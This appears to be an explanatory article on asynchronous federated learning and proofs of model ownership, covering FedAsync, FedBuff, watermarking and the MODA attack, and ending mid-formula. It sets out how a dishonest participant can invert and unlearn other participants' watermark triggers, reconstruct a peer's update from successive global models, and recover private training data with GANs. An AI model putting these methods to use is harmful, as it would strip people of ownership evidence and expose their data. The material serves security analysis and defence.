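# Model theft and loss of ownership in asynchronous federated learning

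## What is asynchronous federated learning, and what does it mean to own the model?

In federated learning, several parties train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each party (a *participant*) trains on its own data and sends a coordinating *server* only its *update*, the resulting change to the model. The server combines the updates into a *global model* and sends it back to the participants. Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning*, uses the name more broadly, for distributed methods that train models where the data originates, but most of what follows concerns the version with a server.

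The term "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a 2016 paper by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google. They had phones in mind, where typed messages could improve a keyboard's next-word predictions without leaving the device.

Keeping data with the participants does little to protect the model, because each participant needs a copy to train it. A dishonest participant can take the global model without contributing to it, leak it, erase the evidence that others helped to build it, or leave the others with a worse model. In *asynchronous* federated learning, the server revises the global model as each participant's update arrives, without waiting for the rest, so participants hold different versions at the same time.

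### Training in rounds

Ordinary federated learning is synchronous. In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, the server starts a round by picking a random fraction of the participants and sending each of them the current model. Each one runs gradient descent on its own data, usually passing over the data several times, and returns the model it ends up with. The server waits for all of them and then takes an average in which participants with more data count for more. For a round in which all $M$ participants take part:

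$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the new global model (a long list of numbers called *weights*), $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training examples $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across all participants. A participant with 600 of 1,000 examples contributes 60% of the new global model.

McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, so by design it sends a full copy of the current model to every selected participant.

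When training runs in rounds, one slow phone holds up everybody. Operators can select 30% more participants than they need and drop the slowest, but according to *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2022), this wastes work and biases the selection. Adding participants doesn't help much either. In the paper's simulations, going from 100 to 1,000 participants per round cut the number of rounds by less than half.

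### Training without rounds

*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) credits the start of the asynchronous line of work to Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*. Their algorithm, FedAsync, mixes each arriving model into the global one immediately:

$$w_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,w_{t-1} + \alpha_t\,w_{\text{new}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha \cdot s(t-\tau)$$

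The arriving model $w_{\text{new}}$ changes the global model from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far any arrival can move the global model. The participant started from version $\tau$ of the global model, and the function $s$ shrinks as the gap $t-\tau$ grows, so older work counts for less.

Xie and colleagues tried three forms of $s$. The first is constant, regardless of an update's age. The polynomial form is $(t-\tau+1)^{-a}$, with $a = 0.5$ in their main experiments. The hinge form gives full weight up to a gap of $b$ and a weight of $1/(a(t-\tau-b)+1)$ beyond it. With their image-classification settings of $a=10$ and $b=4$, an update one step past the cutoff keeps only an eleventh of its weight. Each participant's training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the version it downloaded, which limits how far late updates can shift the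 shared model. In simulations with 100 devices, FedAsync learned faster than FedAvg when updates were fairly fresh, and at about the same speed when they were very old.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a compromise, FedBuff. Participants still train and report at their own pace, but the server collects $K$ updates in a buffer before it changes anything:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_g \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s(d_i)\,\Delta_i, \qquad s(d_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d_i}}$$

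Each $\Delta_i$ is the model a participant downloaded minus the model it had after training, $\eta_g$ is the server's step size, and $d_i$ is the update's age in global updates. The paper recommends $K=10$.

The buffer is there largely for privacy. *Secure aggregation* is a family of techniques, cryptographic or based on protected hardware, that give a server the combined update without revealing any individual one. It can't work if the server changes the model after every update it receives. The buffer also reduced the number of participant trips (one download, some local training, one upload) needed to reach the target accuracy. On a sentiment-classification task, FedBuff needed about 125,000 trips, against 216,000 for the best synchronous method and 309,000 for FedAsync. On a face-attribute task, FedBuff needed 32,000 trips, only slightly fewer than FedAsync's 37,000, while the synchronous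 method needed 104,000.

### Staleness in a worked example

The *staleness* of an update is the number of times the server updated the global model between the participant's download and the arrival of that participant's update. Suppose participants A, B and C need 3, 4 and 10 minutes to train. All three download version 0 at minute 0, the server runs FedAsync, and each participant downloads the new version immediately after uploading. The weight factor in the table is FedBuff's $1/\sqrt{1+d}$, where $d$ is the staleness.

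| Minute | Sender | Version the sender trained from | Global version on arrival | Staleness | Weight factor | Version created, which the sender downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 9 | A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 10 | C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.41 | 6 |

(Xie and colleagues' $t-\tau$ runs one higher than this count, because their $t$ already includes the arriving update.)

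C sends only one update while A sends three, and C's update gets the lowest weight. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this imbalance pulls the global model towards the data of the fast participants, and that buffering doesn't eliminate the bias. With a buffer of $K=3$ and the same arrival times, the server would change the model only at minutes 6 and 10. C's staleness would fall from 5 to 1, but the first buffer would hold two updates from A, one from B and none from C.

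Staleness is a rough measure. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (2026) points out that it usually counts server steps, not clock time, so a staleness of 5 may mean ten minutes or a week. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *FedPSA* that the same staleness can mean a large difference between models early in training and almost none near the end. Most convergence proofs also assume a cap on staleness or on the size of the gradients. Nguyen and colleagues regard the cap on staleness as easy to enforce, and it probably is, since a server can discard anything too old. But in the published FedAsync algorithm, the participant reports $\tau$ along with its model, so a server that keeps no log of its own downloads has to trust the participant about how fresh the work is.

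### Who holds which copy

By minute 10, A has held global versions 0, 1, 3 and 5, B has held 0, 2 and 4, and C has held 0 and now 6. Each has also held the models it trained from those versions. The server has held all seven global versions. Every participant has had a complete set of weights since minute 0, though version 0 is typically just worthless random numbers. The copies get better over time, and once the global model is good, every participant still downloading it has a good copy, even if training is set to continue. A participant can leave with its copy at any point, and the server cannot take it back.

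All of this also applies to federated learning that runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey, lists as a basic threat that a malicious participant can inspect every version of the model the server sends it. The survey adds that secure hardware on the participant's side may limit what it sees. With rounds, however, a participant gets a copy only when the server selects it. In the asynchronous example, a fast participant gets a new copy every time it uploads, so A sees more versions of the model than C does.

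### Evidence inside the model

Every participant has the file, so having it doesn't show who helped make it. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence inside the model. A *watermark* is a secret signal that someone trains into a model so they can later show a link to it, and there are two basic kinds.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to mark a model with a *trigger set*. The owner picks some special inputs, assigns each a wrong label, and trains the model to return those labels while behaving normally on everything else. If a suspect model gives the same wrong answers, it very likely descends from the marked one. With ten possible labels and 20 triggers, a model guessing at random would match them all about once in $10^{20}$ tries. This is *black-box* verification, because anyone who can query the model can do it without seeing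 the weights. The owner also locks the triggers in a cryptographic commitment, which keeps them hidden and prevents anyone from changing them later. Otherwise a cheat could search for inputs that a model happens to get wrong and present them as triggers. The paper's definition of a lasting mark requires that removal be hard for anyone who doesn't know the trigger set, so an attacker has a reason to try to reconstruct it.

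*White-box* verification reads the weights themselves. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hide a string of bits in one layer, and recover bit $j$ with a secret matrix $X$:

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The $w_i$ are the layer's weights, averaged over its filters, and $X$ works best when it holds random numbers. During training, an extra penalty adjusts the weights until every sum has the correct sign. Many different weight settings let a large network perform well, so the penalty has almost no effect on accuracy. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into 576 averaged weights of an image classifier, and its test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% without the mark. The mark remained intact after they pruned 65% of the parameters.

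Both methods were developed for models with a single owner who controls the training. In federated learning, several participants may each want a mark in the same model, and the other participants are best placed to attack it. In their survey *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking*, Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues (2023) frame the ownership question as whether a given participant contributed at all. They also describe the *ambiguity attack*, in which someone forges a second watermark on a finished model so that an outsider, such as a court, can't tell whose claim is real.

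"Ownership" in this literature usually means technical evidence of this kind, which a claimant can show to a third party, rather than legal title. A watermark is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal rights in the model. In the United States, section 201 of the Copyright Act gives copyright initially to the author of a work, makes the authors of a joint work co-owners, and treats the employer as the author of a work made for hire. A watermark test doesn't establish who counts as an author, who was working for whom, or whether copyright covers trained weights at all. Contracts between the participants may matter more than either watermarks or copyright law.

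### Three different losses

It helps to keep apart three things that B and C can lose if A is dishonest.

B and C can still have a good model but lose the proof that they helped to build it. This happens if A strips their watermarks out of the model, keeps its own, and presents the result as A's work. The "model ownership deprivation attack" (MODA) does this in the asynchronous setting.

They can lose control over *access* to the model. A might sell the weights to an outsider, or a free-rider might obtain them by submitting made-up updates. B's and C's watermarks may still be intact, and their copies work as well as before. At best, a watermark helps to show where a copy came from afterwards, but it doesn't prevent copying. B can also lose access if the server stops responding to it, which leaves B with the last version it downloaded.

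They can also lose *quality*, when A sends distorted updates that leave B and C with a worse model. The standard protection is *robust aggregation*, which means any rule for combining updates that limits the influence of outlying or malicious ones. Plain averaging has no such limit. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single attacker who knows the other updates can make the average take any value. If two honest participants send 1 and 2 for some weight, an attacker who wants an average of 50 sends 147.

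*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the middle value for each weight separately and returns 2 in the same example. Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, *Krum*, selects one whole update. With $n$ participants of whom at most $f$ are malicious, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the lowest score. Their guarantee needs $n > 2f+2$, so withstanding one attacker takes at least five participants, and A, B and C are too few. Practitioners tend to prefer *MultiKrum*, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

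No aggregation rule removes the attackers' influence entirely. Bareilles and colleagues measure the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ among themselves. With $f$ attackers among $n$ participants, this ratio can never fall below $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third for two attackers among ten participants. Attackers can therefore move the output further when the honest participants' data differ more.

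These guarantees apply to synchronous rounds, where the server has one update from each participant to compare. FedAsync handles each update as it arrives, so it has no others to compare it with. FedBuff collects $K$ updates, but if secure aggregation hides the individual ones, the server can't run Krum or a median on them outside the protected hardware. The buffer also needn't hold one update per participant. In the example with $K=3$, two of the first three updates came from A, so A would have had the majority in a median over that buffer.

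## How can one participant erase the other participants' proof of ownership?

A participant that wants to pass off the joint model as its own can reconstruct the other participants' watermark triggers from the model, train its copy until it stops responding to them, and leave its own watermark in place. The "model ownership deprivation attack" (MODA), published in 2023 in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, works this way. The attacker needs only the weights, some training data and a part in the joint training, all of which every participant already has.

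MODA assumes that several participants have each put a mark into the same model. This is realistic, since *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) has each participant embed and check its own private watermark. The marks MODA attacks are trigger sets. If the copy A sells no longer returns the wrong labels B chose for its triggers, B's test can't connect that copy to B.

### The steps of the attack

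The code release, *Pytorch implement of MODA*, splits the attack into three stages. In the first, the participants train the model together and embed their trigger sets, while the attacker also trains an auxiliary classifier generative adversarial network (ACGAN).

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a *generator*, which turns random numbers into images, with a *discriminator*, which scores how genuine they look. Each network's training uses the other's output, so the images gradually improve. In an ACGAN, the generator also receives a class label and the discriminator also predicts the class, so whoever trains it can generate images of a chosen class. MODA's attacker trains its generator against the shared model, which already contains every participant's marks.

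This can reveal a trigger because two kinds of input make a marked model give the same answer. A digit classifier with B's mark answers "7" to both a picture of a seven and B's trigger. A generator trained to make the classifier answer "7" can learn to produce either one. If the trigger is a fixed pattern that works on any picture, it may well be the easier one to find.

In the second stage, the attacker uses the generator to produce images that resemble the victims' triggers. In the third stage, unlearning, the attacker trains its copy of the model further on these images until it no longer outputs the secret labels. The attacker knows its own trigger images, so it can keep them in the training data with their wrong labels.

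The attacker, A, does the unlearning on its own copy after the joint training, so it can send normal updates during training. Robust aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it works by limiting unusual updates and A doesn't have to send any. B and C also see no change in their own copies.

According to the code release, the user should stop training the generator once all the watermarks have reached high accuracy and the sample images show the triggers. This would be hard to judge in a real attack. The attacker can't measure the accuracy of B's watermark without B's trigger set, though it could watch its own watermark and assume that the others embed about as quickly. It would also have to recognise a pattern in the sample images that it has never seen, which is easy for a white square and much harder for faint noise.

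MODA's experiments use five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They cover two participants and larger groups, and the documented example has three. They measure the attack's success rate and the model's classification accuracy after the attack. They compare the results with *WAFFLE* (2020), in which a trusted server embeds the mark, and with Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect, which find hidden triggers. The code's instructions don't include scores, so the figures below for how well inversion and unlearning work come from models with a single owner.

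### Three participants and three marks

Suppose A, B and C train a classifier for handwritten digits, and each of them marks it with a small pattern and a secret label. (The patterns and outcomes here are invented for illustration.)

| Owner | Trigger | Secret label | Answer of the joint model | Answer of A's copy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small cross, top left | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | White square, bottom right | 7 | 7 | The digit in the picture |
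| C | Grey stripe, left edge | 2 | 2 | The digit in the picture |

A uses its generator to produce pictures of each of the ten digits. Most are just blurry digits, but the pictures for 7 have a bright blob at the bottom right, and those for 2 have a grey smear down the left side. The pictures for 4 show A's own cross, which A recognises and ignores. A pastes the blob and the smear onto its own training pictures, labels each picture with the digit it really shows, and trains its copy of the model on them. It also includes ordinary digits to maintain accuracy, and pictures with the cross, labelled 4, to preserve its own mark.

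B later finds a suspicious model on the market and sends it 20 pictures of other digits, each with the white square. The joint model would have classified all of them as 7. A's copy classifies at most one as 7, as would a model unrelated to B. A can send it 20 pictures with the cross and get 4 every time.

B and C still hold copies with all three marks, but these copies are limited proof of ownership because they also contain A's mark. A can query B's copy, get its 4s, and accuse B of taking A's model and adding a second mark. Both files are consistent with that accusation, so B would need other evidence, such as dated training records.

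### Does the attack need asynchronous training?

The attack probably doesn't depend on asynchronous training. None of its stages uses staleness, and the documented example sets a dataset and a number of participants but no delays. A participant in synchronous training can also train a generator against its latest copy of the model between rounds.

MODA may use "asynchronous" more loosely than FedAsync does. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an earlier attack with the same basic idea, in which each participant downloads parameters, trains and uploads before the next one starts. The participants can agree in advance on either a "sequential" or an "asynchronous" training procedure. If MODA follows this usage, its participants may update the model one after another, without the large differences in speed that FedAsync is meant to handle. This is a guess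 based on the similarity between the two attacks.

True asynchrony could still help a dishonest participant, because the server merges each update on arrival. *异步联邦学习中隔代模型泄露攻击及防治方法*, a Chinese paper on "inter-generational model leakage", describes how several colluding participants who upload in a particular order can compare versions of the global model and calculate what another participant sent.

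With FedAsync's formula, one participant can sometimes do this alone. In the schedule from the previous section, A downloads version 3 at minute 6. B's upload creates version 4 at minute 8, and A's next upload creates version 5 at minute 9. A therefore knows $w_3$, $w_5$ and its own upload $w_A$. If it also knows the mixing weights $\alpha_4$ and $\alpha_5$, it can work backwards to B's model $w_B$:

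$$w_4 = \frac{w_5 - \alpha_5 w_A}{1-\alpha_5}, \qquad w_B = \frac{w_4 - (1-\alpha_4)\,w_3}{\alpha_4}$$

Suppose both mixing weights are 0.5 and one entry of the model is 2 in version 3 and 4 in version 5. If A uploaded 5 for that entry, its value in version 4 must have been 3, and B must have uploaded 4.

A would then have B's own model, not yet averaged with anyone else's, and could search it for B's mark alone. MODA's documented stages don't include this step. It works only if exactly one other update arrived between A's two downloads. A buffer like FedBuff's would usually leave A with an average of several updates. The Chinese paper's defence, FedAlpha, has the server merge each arriving update with a version picked at random from the last few, and average recent versions to get the final model. In the paper's experiments, this made the leak less likely than in ordinary asynchronous training.

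### Reconstructing data through the shared model

Hitaj and colleagues' attacker wanted private data. Suppose the victim has pictures of classes *a* and *b*, and the attacker has only *b*. Once the shared model is accurate enough, the attacker uses a copy of it as the discriminator and trains a generator until the copy classifies the generated images as *a*. The attacker then gives these images a made-up label, *c*, trains on them, and uploads the result. The shared model then can't easily distinguish real *a*'s from fake *c*'s. The victim's next turn of training corrects this by making the model more precise about what an *a* looks like, which also makes the model a better guide for the generator.

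In Hitaj and colleagues' two-party test on MNIST, the victim had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The attack still worked when both sides exchanged only 10% of the parameters. Good images began to appear once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. In another test, 40 honest participants each had photographs of a different person, and the attacker's generator reconstructed the victim's face even though the attacker had no data.

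Secure aggregation wouldn't have stopped this attack, because it hides individual updates and the attacker works from the shared model. The researchers also tried *differential privacy*, which here meant adding random noise to the parameters that participants share. The attack still worked with a little noise, and a lot of noise made both the attack and the training fail.

The face experiment was easier for the attacker because each class contained only one person, so any typical image of the class revealed that person's face. Trigger images, however, share their label with thousands of ordinary images. A generator set to produce sevens may produce only ordinary sevens, from which A learns nothing about B's mark. A therefore needs some way to steer the search towards the trigger.

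### Rough copies are good enough

Research on *backdoors* had already produced a suitable search. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a model to misuse it later, and technically it is much the same thing as a trigger-set watermark with a fixed pattern. Neural Cleanse (2019), a defence against backdoors, looks for the smallest patch that turns pictures of any kind into a given class $t$:

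$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The pattern is $\Delta$, and the mask $m$ determines which pixels of the picture $x$ it covers. The first term is small when the model $f$ outputs $t$, and the second penalises large masks. For most classes, the patch has to cover much of the picture. If one class needs only a tiny patch, the model probably has a backdoor to that class. The defender can then retrain the model on patched pictures with correct labels. DeepInspect uses a generator for a similar search, and requires neither the weights nor the original training data. Both methods were developed to repair sabotaged models, but they can remove an owner's watermark in the same way.

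Wang, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks*, turned this into an attack on watermarks. Their generator $G$ takes a clean picture $x$ and produces a change $G(x)$ to add to it. Besides the usual GAN loss, which keeps the altered pictures looking natural, training minimises

$$\lambda_1 \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f(x+G(x))_i - f(x+G(x))_t,\; 0\Big) + \lambda_2 \lVert G(x)\rVert_2$$

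The first term reaches zero once the model ranks class $t$ above all the others, and the second keeps the change small. (The paper describes $t$ as the picture's true class. Minimising this expression pushes pictures towards $t$, though, so $t$ has to be the class under suspicion.)

The attacker tries every class and compares the size of the change each one needs. On MNIST, watermarked classes needed a change of 7.1 to 8.0, and every other class needed more than 14. On CIFAR-10, watermarked classes needed 7.1 to 7.7, and the others needed more than 11.

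Wang and colleagues tested two marks, a white square and the word "TEST", both in the lower right corner with the secret label 7. On MNIST, the share of trigger images that got the secret label fell from nearly 100% to between 1.0% and 1.2%, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the share fell to about 1.4%, while accuracy dropped by less than three points.

The reconstructed square looked a lot like the real one on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions were in roughly the right place but didn't resemble the triggers. Unlearning them still removed the marks, so A doesn't have to find B's exact trigger.

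These results used 10% of the original training data. With less data, the attack did more damage to the model, as the figures for the white square on CIFAR-10 show (after 80 passes over the attacker's data):

| Attacker's share of the training data | Accuracy | Triggers that still get the secret label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 86.5% | 99.96% |
| 10% | 84.1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 81.6% | 1.5% |
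| 2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |

In a federation of three equal participants, A has a third of the data, which is far more than it needs, but with 100 equal participants it has only 1%. Judging by this table, A would then be the only participant able to prove ownership, but the model would perform rather poorly.

### Marks without a fixed pattern

Both of Wang and colleagues' watermarks were small patches in a corner of the image, each with a single secret label. Many watermarks are harder to find. Adi and colleagues, for example, used abstract pictures and chose a label for each one separately, so no single patch triggers the watermark.

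In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to remove marks without knowing their type. Their attack relies on traces that most black-box marks leave in the model's weights. These traces arise because trigger images are few and unusual, so owners train on them heavily to make the model memorize them.

Neural Dehydration starts with 250 random images for each class $c$ and adjusts them until the model classifies them as $c$. It also pushes them to match statistics that many image classifiers store in their *batch normalisation* layers, namely the average and spread of the signals passing through each layer during training:

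$$\min_{B}\; \sum_{\hat{x}_i\in B} \mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x}_i), c) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{l} \Big(\lVert \mu_l(B)-\mu_l\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(B)-\sigma_l^2\rVert_2^2\Big) + \ldots$$

Here $B$ is the batch of images, $\mu_l(B)$ and $\sigma_l^2(B)$ are its statistics at layer $l$, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the stored ones. The remaining terms favour smooth images. The trigger images have a large effect on the stored statistics because the owner repeated them often.

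The attack then checks whether all the triggers share one label by adding noise to the images and the model's weights. If they do, the model's predictions for that class tend to stay unusually stable. The attack keeps only one class's images if that class is sufficiently more stable than the others, and keeps all the images otherwise. It splits each batch into images that resemble normal data and images that are more likely to carry the mark, and trains the model to give different predictions for the second group.

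Lu and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images, or 2% of CIFAR-10's training set, to remove all ten kinds of mark they tested. Removing the five marks that use a single secret label lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points. Removing Adi and colleagues' mark lowered it the most, from 93.9% to 86.0%. When the attacker instead had 2,000 unlabelled images from a different dataset, the attack removed every mark except Adi and colleagues'. With no data, the attack could be used only on the five single-label marks. It removed all five and lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 points.

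The paper rescales its watermark scores so that 50% marks the level at which a judge could no longer tell the model from an unrelated one, so a score of 49.3% counts as removal. If that level were 10% of triggers, a model that got no triggers right would still score 44%, and a score of 49.3% would mean that fewer than 9% of the triggers still worked.

In the same study, an adapted version of Neural Cleanse removed a logo-style mark but left two others, including Adi and colleagues', almost intact, with scores of 98.4% and 93.0%. The patches it found for those two were meaningless and looked much alike, because the models had no small patch to find. Any comparison between MODA and Neural Cleanse will therefore depend heavily on the marks tested. A large lead on abstract trigger pictures would be weak evidence of a lead on corner patches, and vice versa.

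Lu and colleagues also tested some defences. Training with strong differential privacy preserved a logo-style mark completely, but the model's accuracy was only 57% even before the attack. A less damaging defence was to add 200 decoy triggers with a single label, which misdirected the attack's search for the mark. At least 95% of the mark survived, and accuracy fell by about three points. This defence probably depends on secrecy, because an attacker that suspects decoys can skip the detection step and treat every class as suspicious.

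Neural Dehydration needs only the finished weights and a little data. If it works as well on a jointly trained model, A can train honestly and attack the final version afterwards, without needing MODA's generator.

### Making near misses useless

The attacks above succeed because a model usually responds to many variations on a trigger. In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these variations *approximate keys* and try to remove them. Mi Zhang and Min Yang worked on both *SEW* and Neural Dehydration.

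They first measure how much random noise a trigger can take before it stops working. The noise level $\sigma$ starts at zero and changes in steps:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + \eta\,\Big(f(x_t+\epsilon_\sigma)_{y_t} - \max_{j\neq y_t} f(x_t+\epsilon_\sigma)_j\Big)$$

The picture $x_t$ contains the trigger, $y_t$ is its secret label, $\epsilon_\sigma$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\sigma$ grows as long as the model scores the secret label above every other label, and settles where the secret label ties with the next highest. A low final $\sigma$ means the model responds only to something very close to the real trigger.

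SEW lowers $\sigma$ by adding "cover" samples to the training data, which are pictures with a noisy version of the trigger and their *correct* labels. The model learns to give the secret label for the exact trigger and the normal answer for close variations. On CIFAR-10 this reduced $\sigma$ from 0.357 to 0.036. The trigger was a patch of 6 by 6 pixels in three colours, or 108 numbers, so the region that can contain working variations shrank by a factor of roughly $10^{107}$.

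After Neural Dehydration, 98.7% of SEW's triggers still worked, compared with 2.7% for the same patch without cover samples. The mark did about as well against two other attacks that search for triggers, MOTH and FeatureRE. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much noise the trigger tolerates. Without cover samples, it tolerates far more than ordinary pictures do, so a search is likely to find it. With them it tolerates less, and a search tends to find natural features of the class first.

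The explanation seems incomplete, though. Low noise tolerance may help a mark survive a lot of the time, but it doesn't guarantee survival by itself. ISSBA, an older mark in the comparison, had a $\sigma$ of 0.037, nearly as low as SEW's, yet only 4.3% of its triggers survived Neural Dehydration. EW, another older mark, tolerated about three times as much noise as SEW, and 88.7% of its triggers survived. The researchers attribute EW's resilience to its embedding method, which gives large weights a much greater role.

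The EW result also conflicts with the earlier paper, in which Lu and colleagues reported removing EW. They also reported removing a mark by Guo and Potkonjak, which kept 93% of its triggers in the newer test. The experiments used different networks (ResNet-18 in the earlier paper, VGG16 in the newer one), which might explain the difference. Either way, the attack is less universal than its original results suggest.

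Because SEW relies on an exact trigger, someone who sells access to a stolen model may be able to spoil the trigger by adding noise to every incoming query. In Qiu and colleagues' test, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced the share of triggers that worked from 100% to 15%. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 93% to 63%, so few sellers would want to add that much noise.

They also left out *extraction attacks*, in which the attacker trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, reasoning that an outsider would need too much data. But a participant in joint training often has a lot of suitable data. Lu and colleagues tried two such attacks on three kinds of mark with a third of CIFAR-10's training set, the share A would have in an equal federation of three. Accuracy fell from about 93% to between 78% and 87%, and the marks disappeared in only some cases. Extraction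 would serve A less well than unlearning, but SEW's results don't rule it out.

### Many owners in one model

Neural Dehydration and SEW were both tested on models with one owner and one mark, so it isn't clear how well they would work when A, B and C all have marks in the same model. Neural Dehydration looks for one class that stands out. If B's mark uses label 7 and C's uses label 2, both classes may stand out but neither by enough, and the attack would then treat all ten classes as suspicious. This might not hinder A much. When Lu and colleagues made the attack treat every class as suspicious for a logo-style mark, it still removed the mark, and the model's final accuracy was 90.7% rather than 93.1%.

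Unlearning in every class could also erase A's own mark. A could restore it afterwards or embed a new one. But a new mark would be absent from B's and C's copies, so A could no longer accuse them of having taken its model.

The attack gets harder as the number of marks grows. To claim exclusive ownership, A must remove *every* other mark, because the owner of any surviving mark can contradict A. Suppose A removes each mark with 98% probability, independently of the rest. With two victims, it removes both marks 96% of the time. With 50 victims, it removes all of them only 36% of the time. The average success rate across victims would be 98% in both cases, so it would not show this difference. With ten possible labels, 50 participants would also have to share labels, and a search for the smallest patch in each class would tend to find one mark and miss the others. A could repeat the search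 after each round of unlearning, but the model would lose some more accuracy.

The evidence comes almost entirely from small image classifiers. MODA's datasets contain small images, and each has ten classes except GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign. Neural Dehydration's main computation grows with the number of classes, although its inventors suggest ways to run several searches together. They expect an attack on a language model to need a different search, perhaps one based on prompts. Qiu and colleagues did embed SEW in text classifiers, using the phrase "I love watermarking" as the trigger, and all the triggers worked afterwards. *IPRemover*, another attack that reconstructs inputs with a generative network, also threatens *fingerprinting*, which identifies a model by its natural decision boundaries without embedding anything.

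Trigger inversion doesn't directly threaten marks that exist only in the weights, like Uchida and colleagues' hidden bits, because it searches for inputs that produce a secret answer, and those marks have no such inputs.

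## Which proofs of ownership survive a dishonest participant?

None of the designs below gives each participant a proof that neither the server nor the other participants could remove. Every design has to specify who embeds the mark and who can check it, and those parties can often erase the mark or forge one. A mark that the server embeds protects the server. Private marks protect individual participants but interfere with each other. A mark that participants can check only as a group is probably the hardest for a lone insider to remove, but it doesn't show which participants did the work.

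### A mark that the server embeds

In *WAFFLE*, a single party owns the model, the server is trustworthy, and the participants are the potential thieves. The owner makes 100 images of random noise, ten for each of ten classes, and adds the same pattern to every image in a class. The server trains the starting model on these images until the model classifies them all correctly, which embeds the watermark. After each round, the server averages the participants' models and retrains the average on the 100 images until the watermark is restored, before sending the result out.

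The server has to repeat this because training on ordinary data gradually removes the mark. When the server embedded it only once, before the first round, the final model gave the intended answer for an average of 27% of the images on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. With retraining, the figure was about 99%. The owner needs 47% to prove ownership, which an unrelated ten-class model would reach with a probability below 1 in $2^{64}$. Retraining added about 3% to the computation and reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

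*WAFFLE* assumes that participants embed no marks of their own, because extra marks might lower the accuracy that everyone wants. MODA assumes the opposite. The server's mark also does not help the participants prove ownership. If the owner sells the model as its own work, the mark supports the owner's claim, and B and C have no evidence. The researchers suggest that the server could give each participant a different part of the mark, but they leave this to future work.

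The researchers tested the mark against trigger inversion. On MNIST, Neural Cleanse didn't detect it. On CIFAR-10, it flagged at most three of the ten classes, and the patterns it reconstructed looked nothing like the real ones. The researchers then told the attackers that every class had its own pattern. Knowing this, one attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data reduced the mark to between 25% and 35%, below the 47% that the owner needs, but the model's accuracy fell from about 86% to about 75%. Ten attackers who pooled their data kept an accuracy of 78% to 81%.

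The researchers conclude that about 10% of the participants must collude to remove the mark from the CIFAR-10 model, and 40% to remove it from the MNIST model. That is reassuring for a network of a million phones, but in a federation of three, A could probably remove the CIFAR-10 mark on its own because it holds a third of the data.

### A private mark for each participant

FedIPR, by Li and colleagues, gives every participant its own evidence. Participant $k$ minimises the sum of three losses:

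$$L_k = L_{D_k}(W) + \alpha_k\, L_{T_k}(W) + \beta_k\, L_{B_k,\theta_k}(W)$$

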